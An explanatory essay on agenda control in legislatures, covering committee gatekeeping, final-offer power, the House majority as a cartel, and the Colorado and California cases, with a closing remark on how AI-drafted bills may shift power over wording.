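# Agenda control in legislatures and what it implies for laws drafted by AI

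## What does it mean to control a legislature's agenda?

Agenda control in a legislature, or agenda power, is "the ability to influence what gets voted on, when, and how" (Cox and McCubbins 2005, *Modeling Agenda Power*). It includes influence over the text that members vote on. It differs from influence over whether members vote for or against a proposal, which works through persuasion, party discipline and favours. Someone in every busy legislature has to hold agenda power because there are more proposals than time to consider them. Members of the US Congress introduce thousands of measures each year, but relatively few reach a vote of the full House of Representatives (Oleszek 2024, *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*).

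### One bill's path through the House

The Raise the Wage Act of 2019 (H.R. 582) would have raised the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. Before reaching a vote, the bill went through several stages, and at each one different people could stop it or change its wording.

Anyone can suggest an idea for a law, but only a member may introduce a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), members and their staff typically take the idea to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers whom each chamber employs to turn members' aims into legal text. House rules do not require this, the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* notes, although the guidelines for certain floor amendments do call for the lawyers' help. The lawyers' wording can change what a law does. At sessions that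 the D.C. Bar described, lawyers from the House office discussed the consequences of writing "may", which leaves an official a choice, instead of "shall", which imposes a duty. The U.S. Code's *Purpose, Policy, and Function* requires the House office to stay impartial on policy and to aim at a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression" of what the House and its members want. Only the sponsoring member can stop the bill at this stage, since a member who dislikes the office's draft can have the text written elsewhere.

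Once a member introduces the bill, the Speaker, who presides over the House and leads its majority party, refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The Speaker does this on the advice of a nonpartisan parliamentarian. H.R. 582 went to the Committee on Education and Labor.

Most bills never get past committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can consider, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full House. The chair can therefore stop a bill by not scheduling it. A majority of the committee can also stop it by voting no, though the Congressional Research Service observes that committees rarely hold a markup they expect to end that way. A bill's text can be changed more freely in committee than at any later stage. The chair normally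 chooses whether the committee works from the bill as introduced or from a new draft, and members can offer amendments, including ones that replace the entire text. H.R. 582 got through committee easily because its sponsor, Bobby Scott of Virginia, was also the committee's chair. The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Raise the Wage Act* (2019) records that the committee sent the bill to the House with an amendment on 11 July 2019.

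A bill that leaves committee joins a list of measures eligible for the floor, meaning debate and votes by the full chamber. Many never reach the floor. The majority party's leaders largely decide which ones do, and by what procedure. For most bills they use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. A party-line bill like H.R. 582 could not have met that threshold, so it needed a special rule, which is a House resolution that sets the terms for debating and amending one bill.

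The Rules Committee writes these resolutions. The majority party holds nine of its thirteen seats, and the committee generally acts on behalf of the party's leadership. A contested bill normally waits if the committee declines to write a rule for it. When the committee does write a rule, it also decides how much of the text other members may try to change. The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* defines an open rule as one that lets members offer any amendment that complies with the House's standing rules. Under an open rule, a member who preferred $12 could have moved to replace $15 with $12. A closed rule effectively removes that chance, so the same member could only have voted yes or no on $15. A structured rule falls between the two and allows only the amendments that the Rules Committee has listed. Oleszek describes open rules as rare today.

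The House Rules Committee voted 8 to 4 for the structured rule under which H.R. 582 came to the floor, according to its *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 582) to Provide for Increases* (2019). Members could offer only one further amendment, with ten minutes of debate, as the manager of the rule told the House in the Congressional Record (2019). The rule also changed the bill itself by providing that the Education and Labor Committee's replacement text, with a modification by the Rules Committee, "shall be considered as adopted", according to the summary in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 582*. Members therefore got no separate vote on the new text. When the bill came up on 18 July, the presiding officer announced the text's adoption before debate began, as the Congressional Record shows.

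This is an ordinary device. Oleszek gives the example of a large energy bill in 2023, where a special rule added an expiry date to some of the bill's provisions on planning the use of federal land. The rule let members offer 37 other amendments but gave them no direct vote on the expiry date, though they did vote on the rule itself. Every special rule needs a majority of the House to adopt it before it takes effect. This nearly always happens, usually along party lines. So the leaders can control the agenda only while the members they constrain, or at least those in the majority party, keep consenting to it.

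The House agreed to the single permitted amendment by 248 votes to 181, according to LegiScan's *US HB582*. A Republican proposal to exempt businesses with fewer than ten employees or less than $1 million in annual gross income failed by 210 to 218, and the bill then passed by 231 to 199, according to *House passes bill to raise minimum wage to $15/hr over six years*, from the postal workers' union NALC. The rule allowed no second amendment, so the Republicans almost certainly used the motion to recommit, a last motion before passage that the House reserves for the minority party.

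After the House passes a bill, the Senate has to agree to the same text, and ending debate there usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The President can then veto the bill. H.R. 582 passed the House but never became law, so the federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour.

### Negative and positive agenda power

The committee chair, the Rules Committee and the Speaker are all gatekeepers, which means a proposal needs their consent before the full chamber can vote on it. Every gatekeeper has at least negative agenda power, the ability to keep a proposal from a vote so that existing law stays in force. A committee chair uses this power, for example, by never scheduling a minimum wage bill. Cox and McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda*, list the usual forms: a chair refuses to hold hearings, a committee votes against sending a bill on, the Rules Committee refuses a special rule, or the Speaker delays.

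Positive agenda power is the ability to bring a chosen proposal to a vote. This takes more cooperation than blocking one, because every gatekeeper must agree for a bill to advance, and a single refusal can be enough to hold it back. House Democratic leaders had that cooperation in July 2019, when H.R. 582 passed the House seven days after it was reported from committee.

How much either power matters depends on two reference points. The first is the status quo, the policy that stays in force if nothing passes, which for H.R. 582 was a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The second is the median member, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other. If all 435 representatives stood in a line from the lowest minimum wage they would favour to the highest, the median would be the 218th. When an issue really can be reduced to one such line, that member's vote decides the majority. Agenda power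 matters when the median member wants to move away from the status quo and a gatekeeper does not.

House rules allow 218 members to bring a bill to the floor without its committee or the Speaker by signing a discharge petition. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023) describes the procedure as difficult by design and rarely successful. Cox and McCubbins go further and assume that appeals to the floor generally take too much effort to undo a leadership's blocking. They acknowledge that this is an assumption of their theory. It matters because if members could easily overturn a gatekeeper's decision, the gatekeeper could do little more than delay them.

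### Why a blocked bill is hard to count

In April 2025 Scott tried again, with a bill to raise the minimum wage to $17 by 2030. By then he was the committee's ranking member, the leader of its minority party (Bobby Scott's office, 2025), and someone else decided what the committee took up. Bill Sponsor's *Raise the Wage Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's introduction and referral to committee, both on 8 April, and no votes. In June 2026 the referral was still the latest action listed on another tracking site (Modern Action, *Raise the Wage Act of 2025*).

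Each member's vote on the 2019 bill is on record, but the 2025 bill has no such record. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether the chair blocked a bill that a majority of the House would have passed or one that would have lost anyway.

The classic statement of this problem is *Two Faces of Power*, by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962). They were responding to a dispute over who held power in American cities. Sociologists tended to find that a small elite did, while political scientists, above all Robert Dahl in his 1961 study of New Haven, found power widely spread. Dahl's rough test was to count how often a person got an important policy started or vetoed someone else's. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this test measured only one of power's two faces. People also have power when they sustain values and rules of procedure that keep an issue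 from coming up for decision at all. Such efforts are sometimes visible, as in the Senate fights over ending debate that the article mentions. But in its most successful form, this kind of power "neither involves nor can be identified with decisions arrived at on specific issues".

Bachrach and Baratz's best illustration is a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor proposed only what it would accept. Similarly, a member of Congress may not bother to introduce a bill that the committee chair is known to oppose.

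The argument has an obvious weakness, because anyone who treats the absence of events as evidence can find power anywhere. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea had never become a useful analytic tool and that it conflated deliberate covert control with the general bias of a political system. The objection seems weaker for a legislature than for a city. A chamber has named officeholders with written powers, and its records show when a bill stopped moving and which committee had it. This considerably narrows down who could have blocked the bill. The records still do not show how a vote would have gone, so any estimate of negative agenda power has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how often the majority party loses the votes that do take place.

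### Blocking, final offers and wording

Discussions of agenda control often run together three powers that can belong to different people and have different limits.

Blocking is the power to keep a proposal from a vote, and it can only preserve the status quo. If the minimum wage is $7.25 and a chair would like it to be $9, refusing to schedule a bill for $17 leaves it at $7.25.

A final offer is a proposal that legislators can vote on but not amend. Suppose the median member wants a minimum wage of $12 but prefers $15 to the current $7.25. If amendments are allowed, $12 has a good chance of winning. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the member must choose between $15 and $7.25, and votes for $15. The proposer has moved the law past the point the majority would have picked, without changing anyone's mind. This depends on the status quo being unattractive. If the minimum wage were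 already $11, the same member would probably vote no.

Wording is the power to choose the text. It is the least visible of these powers and formally the weakest, since members can overrule a drafter at several later stages, but in practice they must first notice what the drafter has done. According to *Raise the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019), from the campaign site 5 Calls, Scott's bill as introduced in 2019 would have raised the minimum wage to $15 in 2024. The version that passed would have taken six years to reach $15. Both are "a $15 minimum wage" in a headline. A headline could also leave out whether later increases follow prices or typical wages, which workers the bill exempts, and whether an official "may" or "shall" enforce it.

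One body can hold all of these powers. The Rules Committee could have refused H.R. 582 a rule, and it limited the House to one amendment and modified the bill's text. The House's drafting lawyers, by contrast, choose words under a legal duty of fidelity to the member and have no formal say in what reaches the floor or whether members can amend it.

Language models, AI systems that produce text from written instructions, now draft bills. A lawmaker who asks one for a minimum wage bill gets a draft with choices about dates, exemptions and enforcement that the lawmaker did not make, so whoever or whatever writes that first draft may hold the power over wording. Sometimes the power to make a final offer and the power to keep proposals off the agenda may come with it. A long draft that arrives the night before a vote can work as a final offer even under an open rule, because nobody has time to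 rewrite it. And in an office that relies on such a system, a proposal that the system will not draft, or never suggests, may never become a bill.

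## How can a committee that only blocks bills change what becomes law?

A committee that can only block bills changes the law by choosing which existing laws the full chamber gets to revise. It releases bills that would replace laws it dislikes and blocks those that would replace laws it likes. Even if every bill that passes has exactly the text the majority wants, the law as a whole will be closer to the committee's views than the majority would choose. The economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay gave the standard account of this power in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983).

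Suppose a law sets yearly spending on a programme between 0 and 100 million dollars. The median member of the full chamber wants 50 million. The committee, treated as one person, wants 70 million. Everyone prefers whichever figure is closer to their own, so the committee likes 60 million and 80 million equally well.

The committee moves first. If it holds the bill back, the status quo stays. If it releases the bill, the chamber debates it under an open rule, and an amendment to 50 will win whatever figure the committee wrote into the bill. In a vote between 50 and 70, for example, the median member and everyone who wants a lower figure will vote for 50, and together they are a majority.

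So the committee is choosing between the status quo and 50. Since 50 is 20 away from what the committee wants, it blocks the bill whenever the status quo is closer than that, meaning anywhere between 50 and 90.

If the status quo is 30, the committee releases the bill because 50 is closer to its ideal of 70, and the law moves to 50. If the status quo is 60, the committee blocks the bill because 50 is further from its ideal. A majority would like to cut spending to 50 but never gets to vote on it.

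A status quo of 80 is more than the committee wants and far more than the median member wants, and both would prefer 70. The committee still blocks any bill, so the law stays at 80. If the committee released a bill at 70, the chamber would amend it to 50, which the committee likes less than 80. The majority cannot commit in advance to leaving the bill at 70.

The effect adds up across many laws. Suppose ten programmes have spending spread evenly along the line at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Without a gatekeeper, the chamber would move all ten to 50. With this committee, the programmes at 55, 65, 75 and 85 stay where they are and the other six move to 50, so the average is 58. The committee has raised average spending by 8, even though the median member fully controlled every bill that passed. *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress*, by Carson, Monroe and Robinson, makes the same point about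 party leaders who can veto bills before a vote. In their account, the leaders' advantage comes from selecting which existing laws come up for revision, and the new bills still land at the floor median.

All of this depends on where the status quo lies, which researchers usually don't know. Thieme argues in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* that this leaves tests of these theories open to selection bias. He tried to supply the missing information with data on the positions that private interests took in the legislatures of Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin.

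### What changes when the committee can make a final offer

Now suppose that the chamber must vote yes or no on the committee's bill without amending it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what happens. They had local referendums in mind, in which a school superintendent or public agency proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level already set by law.

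If the committee takes the superintendent's place, with the same preferences as before, the median member will accept any proposal at least as close to 50 as the status quo is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) The committee proposes the acceptable figure nearest to 70.

If the status quo is 30, the median member will accept anything from 30 to 70, so the committee proposes 70 and gets it. If the status quo is 40, the median member will go no higher than 60, so the committee proposes 60. If it is 60, nothing changes, because a majority would reject any increase and the committee does not want a cut. If it is 80, the committee proposes 70 and the median member accepts. This last case extends the original model, in which the proposer always wants more spending and would leave 80 alone.

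| Status quo | Result if the committee can only block | Result if the committee makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 |

A committee that can only block bills gets either existing law or the median member's favourite policy. If it can make a final offer, it can move policy to 70 or 60. Across the ten programmes spread evenly along the line, average spending is 66 with final offers, compared with 58 under blocking.

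A bad status quo also affects the two powers differently. When existing law is very low, a committee that can only block gains nothing from that power, since the chamber will move the law to 50 with or without it. A committee that can make a final offer does best in that situation. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge is the same whatever the condition of the old one, provided a new bridge is worth building. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve.

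They applied this reasoning to a bill then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Its sponsors wanted to get rid of wasteful programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal suggested that it might strengthen the agencies instead, at least for programmes that a majority wanted to keep, because almost any proposal would look acceptable if the alternative were a budget of zero.

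Oregon allowed a test of the theory. School districts there needed a referendum to raise more than a certain amount each year. State law based that amount on the district's 1916 spending, with growth of 6 percent a year. Many districts had such a small base that their fall-back budget was zero. The model predicts, strangely, that these districts should spend more than otherwise similar ones, because their voters face a worse alternative. If districts simply spent what the median voter wanted, their 1916 spending should not matter.

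The state then changed the rule so that, from 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as many dollars as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the model predicts that a better fall-back will weaken the proposer. It is weaker evidence about legislatures because, as Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge, legislators may have more opportunities than voters in a referendum to trade votes, form coalitions and produce alternatives.

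A proposer who can make further offers may do better still. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of offers, each tailored to the policy that earlier votes have put in place. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to her later proposals. This could not happen on the single line above, because once policy is at 60, a majority opposes every step towards 70, however many offers she makes. The result requires policies with several parts, such as a budget divided among many districts, so that the proposer can find a new majority for each step.

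### Why a majority might leave the gate shut

The blocking model leaves out the discharge petition, which a House majority can use to bypass a committee but rarely does. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) sets out to explain why.

The usual answer was that committees defer to one another. Members of the agriculture committee, for example, leave defence bills to the armed services committee and expect the same in return. Shepsle and Weingast did not deny that members behave this way, but they thought the explanation incomplete, because members often have good reasons to break such a bargain and its terms are vague. They were also only partly convinced that fear of punishment keeps members to it. They retell the story of Senator James Buckley of New York, who tried to shrink a large bill for river and harbour projects. The only result was that the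 committee's chairman removed a project in New York. That kind of retaliation works when a committee regularly writes bills that give separate benefits to many members' districts, but many committees do not write such bills.

Shepsle and Weingast's own explanation was that committees get a second chance to kill a bill after the chamber has voted on it. They illustrate this with a legislature of three members, one of whom is the committee. The bill deals with two issues, so whatever it proposes, a majority will almost always prefer some amended version. The committee member releases a bill that she and a swing member both prefer to the status quo. The third member then offers an amendment. The swing member likes the amended bill even better, but it would leave the committee member worse off than if she had released nothing. Without a second veto, she can't stop it from passing. They credit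 Denzau and Mackay with identifying this danger.

If she has a veto after the floor vote, she would use it on the amended bill, so a vote for the amendment is in effect a vote for the status quo. The swing member prefers the original bill to the status quo and therefore votes against an amendment that he likes. He does so because he anticipates the veto, though to an onlooker it would look like deference to the committee's expertise. The third member can sometimes use the veto to his own advantage. If the swing member cannot explain to his voters why he opposed a popular amendment, he may have to support it. The committee then vetoes the whole bill, which may be what the third member wanted.

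Shepsle and Weingast traced this second veto in Congress to the conference committee. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, each chamber can appoint a delegation to negotiate a single text. A majority of each delegation must sign the agreement, and the chambers then vote on it without amendments. If members of the original committee dominate their chamber's delegation, they can refuse to sign anything they dislike more than existing law.

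The same theory would explain why discharge petitions seldom produce laws. A petition gets a bill past the committee's first veto but not the second, so members have little reason to pursue one.

The conference also lets the committee make something close to a final offer, because neither chamber can amend the conference agreement. If the status quo is 30 on the earlier line, the median member would accept an agreement as high as 70, even though the chamber voted for 50. How far conferees can move the agreement toward 70 depends on the other chamber's delegation and on how much freedom conferees have to depart from the two bills.

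To check that committees dominated these negotiations, Shepsle and Weingast looked at the conferences of 1981 to 1983, leaving out some very large bills covering many subjects. Fewer than 1 percent of the House's conferees and about 1 percent of the Senate's came from outside the committees responsible for the bill. In a sample of 27 of these conferences, members of the relevant subcommittee filled about 90 percent of the House's places and nearly 80 percent of the Senate's. These figures show that committee members were in a position to block a final agreement, but not that members on the floor changed their votes because of it, which is the part of the theory that explains deference.

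Keith Krehbiel raised a more basic objection in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), an exchange published later the same year. He argued that committees had never had a later veto that the chamber could not get round, and that their parent chambers constrained them heavily. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model, and Krehbiel developed his argument in a 1991 book. As Carson and colleagues summarise it, the chamber's median member is the real agenda setter, because any majority can take a bill from a committee, change the chamber's rules or elect a different Speaker.

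On the formal question, Krehbiel seems to be right, and some of the best evidence for his view is in Shepsle and Weingast's own article. They report that as many as three-quarters of public laws never go to conference, although nearly all major bills do. The chambers can instead send amendments back and forth until one accepts the other's text. They can also appoint new conferees if a negotiation fails. The Speaker had discretion in choosing the House's conferees, so committee members filled those places largely by custom. Shepsle and Weingast concede in a note that they can't point to a rule that enforces this custom. Their explanation therefore still relies on some informal deference, even though they meant it to replace an explanation based on informal deference.

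Their theory still has some merit. They observe that a failed conference often damages a bill beyond repair because Congress has so little time. In the last weeks of a session, a veto may therefore work even if the majority could in principle get around it.

### How often legislatures grant a strict right to block

If a majority can get round a committee, the committee has no absolute right to block bills. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2006) examines whether legislatures ever grant anyone such a right and whether they would want to. It defines a gatekeeper strictly, as someone who moves first and can enforce the status quo alone.

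They prove that this arrangement is inferior to giving the gatekeeper an ordinary veto at the end. On the earlier line, a status quo of 80 stays at 80 under gatekeeping, because the committee expects the chamber to cut any bill to 50. If the chamber instead moves first and the committee can veto the result, the chamber knows that the committee would veto 50, so it passes 60, which the committee likes as much as 80. The policy is then 10 away from the median member's ideal instead of 30, and the committee is no worse off. By passing 61, the chamber could make both of them better off than they were at 80.

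A veto and a gate give the same results at the other starting points in the example. A law at 30 moves to 50, because the committee prefers 50 to 30, and a law at 60 stays there. So switching from a gate to a veto never hurts either side in this example, and it helps whenever the status quo lies between 70 and 90, a result economists call Pareto dominance.

The result makes it puzzling that a legislature would ever set up a strict gatekeeper. When the three researchers surveyed the rules of governmental institutions, they concluded that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, even though political scientists routinely build them into their models. The survey was qualitative, so it does not yield a percentage, and its conclusion depends heavily on the strict definition. A US House committee, for example, does not qualify because the discharge procedure exists, even though it seldom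 succeeds.

Even so, gatekeeping does happen. A gate saves the chamber's time, a practical advantage that the line leaves out. A busy legislature might well want committees to discard most bills while keeping a way to overrule them in important cases. The House works roughly this way, and the effect depends on how hard it is to overrule a committee in practice.

### Howard Smith and the civil rights bills

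Howard Smith, a Virginia Democrat and segregationist, could make it hard for bills to get past the House Rules Committee, which he chaired from 1955 to 1967. The committee had twelve members, eight of them Democrats. Smith and William Colmer of Mississippi often voted with the four Republicans, and the resulting tie was enough to deny a bill its special rule. Smith could also decline to call a meeting.

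Smith's position closely matched the blocking model. Existing law did little to stop racial segregation and the exclusion of Black voters. Smith wanted to keep it that way, but a majority of the House wanted to change it.

In 1956, delay in committee was enough to stop a civil rights bill. Smith slowed the bill's progress through his committee, and the House did not pass it until 23 July, by 279 votes to 126. Congress adjourned four days later without a Senate vote on it. A weaker civil rights bill became law in 1957.

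Delay worked less well on the next bill. The House Judiciary Committee approved it in August 1959, and the Rules Committee held it for the rest of the year. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, backed a discharge petition. As the petition approached the number of signatures it needed, the Rules Committee released the bill in February 1960. The House passed it in March by 311 to 109, and it became law in May.

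In January 1961 the House then voted 217 to 212 to enlarge the Rules Committee from twelve members to fifteen, which gave the leadership a narrow majority on most questions. Smith stayed on as chairman and could still delay bills. On 20 November 1963 the Judiciary Committee reported the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but Smith showed no sign of holding hearings on it. Celler started another petition in December. Smith opened hearings on 9 January 1964, and his committee cleared the bill 11 to 4 on 30 January. The House passed it 290 to 130 on 10 February.

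Supporters avoided two further obstacles that year. The Senate voted to take up the House bill without sending it to the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, was another determined opponent. The Senate passed an amended version in June, and the House accepted it unchanged, so the bill never went to conference. President Johnson signed it on 2 July. The majority had bypassed both a committee and the conference on a major bill, much as Krehbiel says a majority can.

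The petition worked as a threat in both 1960 and 1964, without having to collect all its signatures. Brookings (2016) suggested that a petition, or the threat of one, might also have moved a reluctant leadership in a later stalemate over immigration reform.

But civil rights bills had unusually large majorities, and Smith's committee had more success against bills with less support. In May 1960 the House passed a bill for federal aid to schools by 206 votes to 189. The Senate had passed its own version, and the Rules Committee killed the bill by refusing to let the House go to conference. This was the kind of veto after a floor vote that Shepsle and Weingast describe, although the committee using it had not written the bill. A petition needed signatures from a majority of the whole House, so it would have failed even if all 206 members who voted yes had signed.

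### The cost of getting round a committee

Smith's record suggests adding one more number to the line, for how much trouble it is for the majority to get round the committee. The trouble includes the time it takes to collect signatures, the floor time other bills lose, and the favours an angry chairman can withhold afterwards. Suppose it is as bad for the median member as having the law 15 further from the ideal figure.

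With a status quo of 60, moving the law to 50 is worth 10 to the median member, which is less than the cost, so the committee's block holds. With a status quo of 80, moving the law to 50 is worth 30, so the majority bypasses the committee. The committee can therefore protect laws between 50 and 65, whereas in the original model it could protect everything up to 90. If the cost were zero, the committee could protect nothing, which is close to Krehbiel's picture of Congress. If the cost were 40 or more, the committee would have all the power it has in Denzau and Mackay's model.

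Much of the argument about committee power is about how much trouble and delay it takes to override a committee. A committee's formal power is fairly small. The rules send bills to it first and let its chair set the timetable, but a determined majority can overcome both. Most of the power to stop a bill for good comes from the trouble and delay of doing so. A committee should therefore be strongest on matters that most members care little about, because even a modest amount of trouble will deter them. It should also grow stronger as a session runs out, as Smith's did in 1956, when the bill's supporters had the votes to pass it in the House but only four days were left for the Senate to act.

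## Does the majority party decide which bills reach a vote?

In the US House, the majority party can keep most bills it dislikes from reaching a vote, and it rarely loses a vote. Political scientists disagree about how much its power to block bills explains why it loses so rarely. A majority party whose members agree with one another would seldom lose a vote even if it had no say over the agenda.

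### The majority party as a cartel

Cox and McCubbins compare the majority party to a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit what reaches the market. Members of the party hold the offices that control the agenda. In exchange, these officeholders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party opposes it. The other members support the leadership on procedural votes, such as the vote to adopt a special rule, even when some would prefer a different result on the bill itself.

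According to the theory, members make this bargain because of elections. Many voters know little about their own representative and vote by party label, so all of a party's candidates gain from a good party record and suffer when the party looks divided. No member has much reason to protect that record alone, so members give the job to leaders, who lose their offices if the party loses its majority.

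Cox and McCubbins date the House cartel to 1890, when the House adopted new rules under Speaker Thomas Reed. Until then the minority could stall business in so many ways that either party could block a bill. Reed had said in 1880 that "the best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch". In the early 2000s Speaker Dennis Hastert said openly that he would bring up only bills that most of his party supported, a practice now known as the Hastert rule.

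The spending line shows which laws such a party would protect. Suppose the floor median still wants 50 million dollars, and the median member of the majority party wants 65 million. The leaders act for the party's median, so they face the same choice as the committee that wanted 70. A bill that reached the floor would move spending to 50 million, which is 15 million away from what the party's median wants. The leaders therefore block the bill whenever existing spending is closer than that, between 50 and 80 million.

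The party would lose a vote in exactly those cases. If a programme is at 60 and a bill would cut it to 50, everyone who wants less than 55 votes for the cut. They form a majority because they include the floor median. But most of the majority party wants more than 55 and votes no. Political scientists say that a bill "rolls" the majority party when it passes against the votes of most of the party's members. If the leaders block every bill between 50 and 80, no bill rolls the party. Cox and McCubbins therefore predict that a majority party's roll rate, the share of votes on which this happens, should be zero.

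The bargain is hardest to explain for party members whose views are near the middle of the chamber. A member who wants the programme set at 52 would prefer 50 to 60, and could get 50 by joining the minority party to force a vote. She will let her party block the vote only if it gives her something she values more than the change from 60 to 50.

### Why a low roll rate proves little

The minimum wage vote of July 2019 rolled the Republican minority, because most Republicans voted no and the bill passed. Majority rolls are much less common. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2023) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of final passage votes on bills in Congress rolled the majority party between 2013 and 2021. In April 2024, a bill giving military aid to Ukraine rolled the Republican majority, even though the Republican Speaker had brought it to the floor. It passed the House by 311 to 112,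 with 101 Republicans in favour and 112 against.

That roll rate is very close to the zero that cartel theory predicts. Krehbiel, who had argued that the chamber's median member really sets the agenda, objected that roll rates exaggerate the power of parties, especially the majority party.

A party is rolled when a bill passes even though most of its members voted against it. This happens less often to the majority party partly because it has more seats. If it holds 235 of the House's 435 seats, it can be rolled only when at least 18 of its members vote with the other side, while a united majority can roll the minority without any minority votes. So the majority will have a lower roll rate even if nobody controls the agenda, as long as its members usually agree.

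The ten programmes used earlier, with spending at 5, 15 and so on up to 95, show how hard it can be to tell agreement from agenda control. Suppose the median member of the majority party wants 65 and the median member of the minority party wants 30. Without a gatekeeper, the chamber holds ten votes and moves every programme to 50. Three of these votes roll the majority and four roll the minority. If the majority's leaders control the agenda, they block the three bills that would roll their party, leaving seven votes.

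Suppose instead that the majority party is larger and more united, so that the floor median wants 60 and the party's median wants 62. Nobody blocks anything, so the chamber moves all ten programmes to 60, and no vote rolls the majority.

| Situation | Votes held | Votes that roll the majority | Votes that roll the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided majority, no agenda control | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Divided majority, leaders block bills | 7 | 0 | 4 |
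| United majority, no agenda control | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A researcher who sees only the votes would find almost the same roll rates in the last two cases. The majority roll rate is zero in both, and the minority roll rate is nearly 60 percent in one and 60 percent in the other. But the leaders kept three laws from changing in one case and did nothing in the other.

The united majority is a realistic case. Wiseman and Wright (2008) studied 150 years of the US House, using scores that place members on a left-to-right scale based on their votes. They found that the chamber's median moves predictably toward the majority party's median as the majority's size and ideological make-up change. They concluded that theories based on the median member and theories based on parties complement each other more often than they conflict. In the example above, the leaders of the united majority would have little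 to block even if they had the power, because their party and the chamber want almost the same thing.

Krehbiel also modelled a House in which members vote only according to their own preferences, with some randomness, and found that the real House's votes were consistent with it. Low roll rates are therefore poor evidence of party power, but parties may still have power, because the same votes are also consistent with cartel theory.

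### Colorado and California

Separating the two explanations requires a legislature where control over the agenda changes but the members' preferences don't. *Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, 2010) identifies two cases that come close.

In Colorado in the 1980s, a committee chair could kill a bill by refusing to schedule a hearing. Insiders called this the "pocket veto", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* (2019). The Republican leaders could also stop a bill after it left committee. Democrats in the legislature tried to change these rules and failed, so a coalition of 23 groups, including Common Cause and the League of Women Voters, asked voters to approve the GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") amendment. It guaranteed every bill a hearing and a vote in committee, and a floor vote if it passed committee. The amendment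 passed in 1988 with 72 percent of the vote (Kousser 2010, *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore True Majority Rule*).

In the next session, the Republican majority's roll rate rose, and more bills passed with the support of Democrats and moderate Republicans. The rise in rolls seems to have been small. Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, an unsigned student summary of a 2005 draft of the study, describes majority rolls as rare with or without agenda control and calls that part of the evidence very weak. The summary finds more support for the theory in the content of the bills, since far more bills that moved policy to the left passed after Colorado's Republican majority lost control of the agenda.

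Colorado is an imperfect test of agenda control because GAVEL also barred party caucuses from binding their members to vote a certain way. Some Republicans may have voted with Democrats after 1988 because they were newly free to, rather than because different bills were reaching them.

In California, the same legislators voted in a single session on some bills that the majority party's leaders had screened and on others that they had not, which allowed a comparison between the two. The legislature guaranteed every bill a vote in the committee for its subject, but a bill that would cost the state $150,000 a year or more then had to get through the "Suspense File" of the Appropriations Committee. Shortly before the deadline for bills to reach the floor, the committee held one hearing on a hundred or more of these bills. On the eve of the hearing, the majority party's leaders met the committee's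 chair and staff and decided which ones would get a vote, and the rest died. Cheaper bills skipped this process.

Democrats held the majority in the State Assembly's 1993–94 session. Cox and colleagues looked for bills that passed with mostly right-of-centre support, since Democratic leaders would most want to stop those bills. Kousser reports that 8 percent of the bills that came off the Suspense File fit this description, compared with 14 percent of the bills that bypassed it.

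Centre-right majorities passed eight of the roughly 100 bills that came off the Suspense File and 84 of the roughly 600 others. If expensive bills would otherwise have passed this way as often as cheap ones, the leaders stopped about seven that a centre-right majority would have passed. With numbers this small, some of the gap could be chance. The expensive bills may also have differed in other ways, although Kousser notes that the two groups passed by similar average margins, 60 to 13 and 61 to 10. The researchers also got similar results when they compared only bills from the same committees with similar fiscal labels.

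The two parties looked sharply polarised on bills that had come through the Suspense File, with almost nobody in the middle, but many of the same legislators looked moderate on the cheaper bills. Leaders had held back the bills on which moderate Democrats would have sided with Republicans, so those Democrats had fewer chances to vote against their party.

Researchers usually infer what legislators want from how they vote. If leaders choose which bills reach a vote, a party can look more united than it is. A study that attributes low roll rates to the party's apparent unity may then be treating an effect of agenda control as a shared preference, which weakens part of Krehbiel's objection.

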